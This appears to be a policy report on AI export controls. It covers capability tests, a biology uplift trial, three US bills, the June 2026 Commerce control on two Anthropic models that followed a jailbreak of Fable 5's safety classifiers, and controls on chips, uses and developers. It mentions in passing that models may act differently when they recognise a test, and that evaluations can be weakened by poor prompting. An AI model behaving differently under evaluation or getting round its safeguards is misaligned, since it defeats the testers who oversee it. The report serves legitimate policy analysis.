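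Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course in using language models, but no laboratory instructions. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

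The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

Some other results were more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

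So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

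Officials in the invented example wanted to know whether r was above 1.5. An r of 1.42 would mean 0.042 extra attacks a year, just under their limit of 0.05. An r of 2.62 would mean 0.16 extra attacks, more than three times the limit, and an r of 0.74 would mean fewer attacks than before. Even the largest trial of its kind can't show whether these models were over the limit. The example also applies the estimate to a whole weapons project, though it describes only single laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against using the estimate as a worst case.

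The officer can still learn from the trial that specialists and experienced forecasters were too pessimistic about the safety of mid-2025 models, since they had expected 27% of the group with models to finish. But export controls are often aimed at state weapons programmes, which employ trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more out of a model because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. A trial with beginners is therefore weak evidence for approving a sale to a foreign military laboratory, and weaker still if the model was released in late 2026.

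### Why a failed test proves so little

When a model succeeds on a test, it has the ability. When it fails, there are many possible reasons. Suppose it fails all n of its attempts. The highest success rate that this result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
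| 299 | 1% |

An attacker whose model succeeds 22% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The same model would fail twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so twelve straight failures in testing don't rule out a very useful weapon. Testers could afford many more attempts, since 299 runs at $168 each would cost about $50,000. But those runs would test only one way of using the model on one network, and repeating them wouldn't show what a better prompt or tool would have achieved.

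GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never solved Zero Energy, but AISI accepts that it might have with more time, a larger output limit or different prompting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. An official who saw only Sol's failures on the British range would have missed a lot of hacking ability.

When OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it treats the model as dangerous until it has good evidence to the contrary. That is sensible when the result is extra safeguards. An export control written this way would require a developer to get a licence unless it could show that its model lacked the ability. Hardly any developer of a strong model could show this, so the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

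### Findings that go out of date

Developers often keep improving a model without changing its name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The earlier version completed it in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had managed before. A licence would need to identify the exact weights tested.

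Buyers can improve a model too. In Hong and colleagues' trial, wrong DNA sequences held people back, but the researchers note that newer systems trained specifically on genomic data make far fewer such mistakes. If an official had approved an export because the model was bad at DNA sequences, the buyer could have fixed that weakness by connecting the model to one of these systems. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the results may not show how they would behave in use.

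Test results often arrive after the decision they should inform. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and AISI published its report on 1 December. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but other governments and the public had to wait for the report. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, six months after its last session. By then, developers had replaced most of the models in the trial. Even a test shortly before release may come too late for a deemed export licence.

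In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

The British range somewhat supports this doubt. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. One OpenAI model failed every attempt and a later one solved every completed run, so the range gave no warning in between. Scores on Irregular's challenges rose less abruptly, from 15% to 38%. Tests with many levels of difficulty therefore give better warning than a single pass-or-fail test, although biology has few that measure practical work.

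### Three bills in Congress

Three American bills of late 2026 would write tests of this kind into law. They would regulate the release of models, not their export, but officials would face the same problem of deciding what a model can do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls, and let the government block dangerous models.

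| Bill and main sponsors | Who tests | Who may block release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, because every covered model needs approval first |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government, though there are no binding federal safety standards |

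All three target the most advanced models. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any substantial later modification, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Its sponsors thus used compute to select the models and left the harder questions to evaluators, much as Koessler and her co-authors recommend.

The July text also defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It set no numerical threshold for likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which leaves a great deal to the regulator's judgment.

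The bills differ most when a test is inconclusive, as tests meant to show that a model lacks an ability usually are. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer without approval has to wait. Under a power to block, officials need a reason to stop a model, so one that nobody has shown to be dangerous can go ahead. The SAFE AI Act is in between, since models would also have to meet government standards. An export licence works like the MONITOR Act's approval, so officials can refuse when they are unsure, but developers bear the consequences of every inconclusive result.

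Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. That would suit export control well, because evaluators might find a capability before foreign staff had access to the model. Although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, only seven months separated the first completed run on The Last Ones from AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

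The three bills are milder in one respect than an earlier proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Their 2025 bill would have banned developers from deploying a model unless they took part in testing by the Department of Energy, and it explicitly counted open-source release as deployment. Violators would have been fined at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update. Developers could avoid entry 4E091 by publishing a model's weights, but doing so would not have exempted them from the bill's testing requirement.

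### How officials could rely on tests more safely

Officials can allow for uncertain tests by setting a safety margin. Suppose they believe that a model becomes seriously dangerous when it can solve half of Irregular's challenges. They could require a licence for any model that solves at least 25%. GPT-6 Astra, at 38%, would need one, but Sol, at 15%, would not. A margin works only if it is wider than the usual increase in score from one model to the next. Here the increase was 23 points, so a margin of 25 points would have been just wide enough.

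The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast the capabilities of developers' models grow, or the compute and other inputs used to develop them. Smaller steps in capability would make any margin more dependable, but officials would still need good tests to measure that growth. A limit on inputs would be easier to check.

Testers can also repeat their tests whenever a new version or a better tool appears. If users only have online access, the developer can tighten its safeguards the same day it gets a bad result. If the weights are in a foreign data centre that the developer runs, a licence could expire unless the model passes again. Once a foreign buyer has its own copy, a new test can only inform decisions about later exports.

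Evaluators who work inside the company can start earlier and see how hard its staff tried to elicit dangerous abilities. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors of this kind one of the most promising suggestions. These monitors would need to hire people with rare skills, many of whom would need security clearances for weapons tests.

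Regulators must also decide how exact the legal wording should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding more rules as regulators learn. This assumes that developers can cope with uncertainty in the meantime.

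That assumption is riskier in export control, where a company that misclassifies a product may break the law by shipping it. An entry for models that "can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets" would leave many developers unsure whether their models were covered. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by judging each model themselves and telling its developer the result, as they did for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The classified cyber benchmark works similarly but uses a fixed set of tests.

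### Test findings as a control parameter

A developer can get test results before it exports the weights if suitable tests exist and it waits for the results. A run on the Zero Energy range takes hours or days, but building the range took five months, and a laboratory trial takes longer. In borderline cases, the developer also can't classify its own model with confidence, because the classification depends on expert judgement.

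A test finding does not reliably hold after a model is transferred, because it applies to one version of the weights with one set of tools, and the buyer can change both. Testers can try likely improvements in advance, which gives the officer a better idea of what the buyer might achieve, but they cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet.

A developer that tests its own model can easily make it look less capable than it is. It can use weak prompts or stop the runs early, and the model it sells will be just as good. This is easier than staying under a compute threshold, which requires giving up some performance. Outside evaluators with full access and their own methods prevent most of this manipulation, so the control's reliability depends on how much access they get.

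Realistic tests of a model's hacking ability indicate its danger better than compute or a general benchmark score does. Tests of its biological capabilities are a weaker guide, because the harm also depends on the user's skill and equipment, and the people in a trial may be quite unlike the buyer.

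## What happened when the United States controlled two AI models by name?

Officials who have no numerical threshold or test can control a model that worries them by name. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department controlled two Anthropic models this way, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It withdrew the control 18 days later.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

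Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told senior officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the government uses to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence.

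In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

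On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations he named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
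| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | US organisations approved on 26 June |

The figure of more than 100 comes from Fortune (2026). When the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

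### Stated and reported reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no details. The company understood that the real trigger was the jailbreak Amazon had used to get past the safeguards.

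Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, speaking for the government's side, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he also said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

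Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

This comparison comes from Anthropic, the company subject to the controls, and it answers only part of the worry. Getting past Haiku 4.5's safeguards exposes little more hacking ability, but Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's hacking ability behind its classifiers, so officials could reasonably fear that one small gap meant larger ones. But Anthropic reports that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

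In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and computing power for their research.

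Anthropic describes no change to the model's weights. A list entry depends on the item's properties, but this control ended because of a new filter on the company's service and a set of promises.

Politics may have played a part too. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but a published criterion would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

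### The powers Commerce used

Commerce had no list entry it could apply. The only entry for general-purpose models, 4E091, covered weights but not online access, and BIS had never enforced it. Lutnick therefore cited two other powers.

One power, in section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that an export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. It is a kind of catch-all control. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

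The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, so even a hospital in Denmark would have needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the risk, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The best argument for a worldwide requirement is probably that an intelligence officer can open an online account under a false name from almost anywhere.

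### Is answering a prompt an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. But customers of Fable 5 never receive them, so controlling the weights alone would have affected only foreign employees who handle them, perhaps including people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. To cover customers, Commerce had to treat online access as an export as well.

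A deemed export has to be a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that customers receive neither, because they send a prompt and get an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also said that using cloud software remotely was not an export as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill is evidence that BIS does not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass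 laws just to remove doubt.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because customers can distill a model from its answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this to its models. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can barely read. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a prompt a release.

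Comparing distillation to reverse-engineering source code is persuasive as a legal argument, but it describes the risk less well. Reverse engineering is slow and inefficient, while distillation can greatly reduce the compute a developer needs.

Under another theory, each answer is the export, which could apply to instructions for building a listed hacking tool. The customer receives the answer, so nobody has to argue about whether there was a release. But Lutnick named the models rather than a type of answer, and he didn't identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Most answers have nothing to do with such items. As Rozenshtein notes, a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

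Sanctions law does cover some cloud services, for example in the measures against Russia. But it is based on a different statute, which protects "informational materials", and these might include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute (The Next Web, 2026). The outcome of the suit is unclear. Lutnick withdrew the control a week later, which undid most of what Legion was challenging, and courts seldom rule on orders that no longer apply. Unless Congress or a court settles whether Commerce has this power, BIS could use the same reasoning again.

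### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In several of them, the members asked for information that a control list normally provides. They asked what guidance other developers could use to judge whether their own systems might face similar restrictions. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated all of them against the same standard. They also asked what would lead the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide.

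A company about to release a model as good at finding software flaws as GPT-5.5 might try to work out a rule from the Anthropic case.

- If the rule covers any model that can do what Amazon demonstrated, the company needs a licence, and so does nearly every other developer.
- If it covers only models with the hacking ability of Mythos 5, the company is free to sell.
- If it covers any model whose safeguards somebody has partly bypassed, the answer depends on what outsiders discover after release. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

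A steel mill can get a single answer by measuring its bar against 1,950 MPa, but the facts of this case fit all three rules.

The condition for lifting the control was just as hard to generalise. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick referred to "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, but Axios noted that it wasn't clear exactly how Anthropic had resolved the concerns. Another developer could build a similar classifier and still not know whether it had to block 99% of attempts or only 90%.

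As a partial remedy, Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Developers would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same work. The scale would help governments decide when a gap in a model's safeguards justifies action, although people would still have to judge each score.

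### The case for naming

The strongest argument for naming models is speed. Commerce sent its letter about a day after Amazon raised the alarm, whereas changes to the Wassenaar list usually take many months to reach national law. The department also lifted the control quickly, while repealing entry 4E091 took a year and a half.

Controlling a model by name also means regulators don't have to predict which property will matter. The concern in June was a gap in a safeguard, which neither training compute nor a place in a general ranking would have measured. Naming models also avoids restricting harmless ones that used as much compute as a dangerous one.

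BIS moved quickly partly because it consulted fewer people. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. Kessler's point answers the objection for the military-intelligence provision, but it is less convincing for the power over emerging technology, because the four members of Congress had pointed to a section of that law that requires an interagency process and public notice.

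Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said that the government had evaluated the risks itself and that such assessments are the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had led to the control, though they may have reached that view only after the letter went out. An interagency review might have revealed this earlier.

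Restricting a model too hastily can also do harm. Defenders had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and they lost access overnight. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects most to the "total lack of rules" about how the government can switch off a model.

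Acting quickly helps only while the developer still controls the model. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off within hours because customers used it over the internet. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, a letter three days later would have come too late.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could combine the two methods by naming a model first and publishing a parameter later. The American list has a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Once officials knew which technical properties worried them, they could publish those properties there for every developer to read. Commerce could still act as quickly as it does by letter, and the period of uncertainty would be limited. This would work only if officials can find a suitable property, and all the candidates so far have serious weaknesses.

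### Approval without a licence

The letter named only Anthropic but also affected other companies. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview at the government's request, and told officials which partners would get it. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later, according to an 8 July report cited by the Center for American Progress.

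Companies officially take part voluntarily. The executive order of 2 June created no licensing requirement, and the White House describes Gold Eagle, its programme for early access to new models, as optional. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that the programme works more like a gate, because officials approve the list of partners who receive a model first. Kessler's testimony supports that reading. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that the industry now knows the bureau can restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypasses the order's process.

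This arrangement gives officials much of the power of a licence requirement, but developers have no published rule to check or challenge. Only a select group of firms has seen the framework for reviewing models, so small companies have the most reason to complain. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

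Later announcements have not filled the gap. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

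In early October Trump announced a four-member Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under Jay Clayton. It is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The force could eventually publish criteria for approving models, but renaming the technology "super intelligence" does not provide a standard developers can measure their models against.

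### Does a name pass the four tests?

Once officials have named a model, its developer can classify it without a laboratory, but until then the developer can only guess. Three days after releasing its models, Anthropic learned that they needed a licence. Controlling models by name therefore does worse on the first test than controlling them by compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

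A model may change after transfer while the name used to control it stays the same. A buyer who held the weights could train them further and rename the result. This problem did not arise with the June letter because Anthropic's customers had only online access.

Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the export limits, but a control that names a model has no performance limit to design under. Anthropic could in theory have released a slightly different model under a new name, but BIS could have sent another letter the next day. A more realistic way for a developer to avoid being named is to stay on good terms with officials, which doesn't require reducing a model's performance.

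How well a control that names models targets the danger depends entirely on the judgement of the people who choose the names. Commerce chose what Anthropic describes as the best model in the world at finding and exploiting software flaws, which was a sensible choice. But if Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique got nothing out of Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't get from several weaker models, all of which stayed on sale.

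## Would it work better to control chips, uses or developers?

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how American export controls on AI began with chips in 2022, reached model weights in 2025 and covered two named models in June 2026. In November 2026 the controls returned to chips. A government can also control the intended use of a model or regulate its developer. Controlling chips, uses or developers doesn't require a number that separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and no such number has worked well so far. But each approach controls something less directly connected to the harm than the model itself, and each misses some dangerous models completely.

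### Chips and rented computing power

A chip suits a control list almost as well as maraging steel does, because its designers choose its speed and a laboratory can measure it. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires exporters of certain chips to China to certify that a third party in the United States tests the chips to verify their performance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes export controls on hardware as reasonably effective when the item is physical and traceable.

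Chips also come from very few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had found that they regulate their largest training runs properly. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

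The weakness of chip controls is that the same chip can train a hacking model or a weather model. Controlling chips therefore adds a fourth imperfect link to the three between training compute and risk. If each link has a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the controlled item and the risk falls from about 0.5 to about 0.4.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud services also exempted rented computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

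A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to those companies' subsidiaries. A data centre's operator also needs a licence if it starts serving these customers after the chips arrive, and operators already serving them had 90 days to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies from this requirement.

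The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the aim is to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. It worries that such models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the narrower purpose of stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on shipments.

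"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, the score American rules have used for chip speed since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share resources and workloads as a single system. An Nvidia H200 scores 15,832, so a customer exceeds the threshold with 758 of them.

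On 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the chips run at half their peak speed, a customer just below the limit could complete these training runs:

| Training compute | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 × 10²⁴ operations, like the invented hacking model C | 2 months |
| 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold | 10 months |
| 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft | 8½ years |

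Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. The rule therefore makes it impractical to train the largest models on rented American chips while staying below the limit, which is most of what BIS wants. But it does little to prevent the training of a small model built for attack. A customer could also rent from several unlinked data centres and stay under the limit at each, which would be awkward for training one large model but convenient for running many copies of a finished one.

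The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a retailer or social media company shows each user. BIS considers that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a big legitimate business, but it makes a hardware control depend on how the chips are used. A social media company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and train a language model on them at night. It would then need a licence, and the data centre's operator would have to notice the change.

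Even a perfect chip rule would not restrict models that already exist. An essay in Just Security (August 2026) argues that export controls can delay a rival and make it harder to reach the most advanced AI, but can no longer determine who leads, because open-weight releases and the developers who adapt them have spread innovation around the world. Running a published model with 2 trillion parameters takes about fifteen H200s, 2% of the number that would trigger the rule.

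### Uses and users

A use-based rule applies to what somebody does with a model, regardless of how the developer built it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for such rules. A model that screens job applicants has one purpose, so a regulator can write rules about fairness in hiring and test whether the model meets them. General-purpose models have no purpose in common, so a rule for all of them can refer only to features they share, such as size and training compute, which don't correspond to any particular harm.

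Wang and colleagues also warn that technical definitions push companies to get the same result by other methods. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. This produced commercially useful traits without falling under the rule, but the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. Nvidia's special chips for China are a closer example from export control.

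The catch-all controls in export law already restrict exports by use, but they cover few uses of AI outside weapons of mass destruction and the armies of embargoed countries. SIPRI suggests that states name other uses of AI that should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. It also proposes extending military end-use controls to more destinations and buyers where someone might divert a model or use it for grave human rights violations.

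Use-based rules work best for small military models that compute thresholds miss. Suppose a drone manufacturer in a country not under an arms embargo wants to buy the weights of a small image-recognition model to use for selecting human targets. The model is far below any compute threshold, it appears in no ranking, and its developer made it to count cars, but a control on autonomous weapons would still cover the sale. Such rules require governments to agree on which uses to name, which they have not yet done.

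The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to know what the model will be used for. The drone manufacturer might say it wants to count cars. A developer that suspects a lie can at least ask questions and refuse the sale, but a developer that publishes its weights has no individual buyers to question.

As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, people who download a model can also combine it with other models, build it into an autonomous agent and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

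Governments could require developers to check who downloads a model. A second essay in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access, and that export controls do little to prevent domestic misuse. The first user to pass the check could also upload the model somewhere else, where others could download it without a check.

Wang and colleagues allow technical thresholds as a last resort, under three conditions: rules about use must be demonstrably impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the threshold's benefits must outweigh its harms. I think open-weight models with strong hacking ability meet the first condition, because nobody can observe their use, and AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are good evidence for the second. The third is much less certain, because defenders would lose the same tool. For biology, the trial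 with novices makes the second condition harder to meet as well, at least for models from mid-2025.

### Developers

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced models instead of individual models. The rules would apply to a company based on its characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research and development.

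A rule covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research would apply to a hypothetical company that spends $3 billion. The company would have to follow the rule for everything it builds, including a protein model that cost $70,000 to train, which a compute threshold for general-purpose models would not cover. Officials would know which companies to watch before any of them started training, and a company could not escape the rule by using better algorithms that need less compute. Spending is also fairly easy to audit, though the rule would have to count a whole corporate group together so that a company could not avoid it by moving research into subsidiaries.

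There are good reasons to give these companies special duties. Wang and colleagues point out that they are few, that much of the industry depends on their models, and that they can still control what they release. But courts usually hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and the maker of a general-purpose product cannot foresee most of its uses. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes people plan by telephone.

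Spending is a poor guide to danger when developers can copy or build on other companies' models. A start-up with ten employees could download a published model, train it on exploits for a few thousand dollars and sell the result abroad. Another start-up could distill a leading model through ordinary paid access. Neither would come close to a billion-dollar spending threshold, and the large company whose model they copied might not know they exist.

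The EU AI Act partly deals with this by making a company that substantially modifies somebody else's system its legal provider, with the duties that follow. Wang and colleagues doubt that courts can easily divide responsibility this way, because nobody can separate a retrained model into the original developer's part and the modifier's part. The Act also would not affect a start-up outside Europe that never sells there.

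An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers should have the same duty as others to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Such a duty applies before release, which is the only time the developer can act. It doesn't reach developers in countries without such a law.

### After publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that the model's users still need and that few companies supply. The possible chokepoints differ a lot in how much controlling them could achieve.

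Chip controls can limit anyone who wants to serve a large published model to millions of customers, because that takes thousands of chips. They cannot stop a criminal group that needs only a few.

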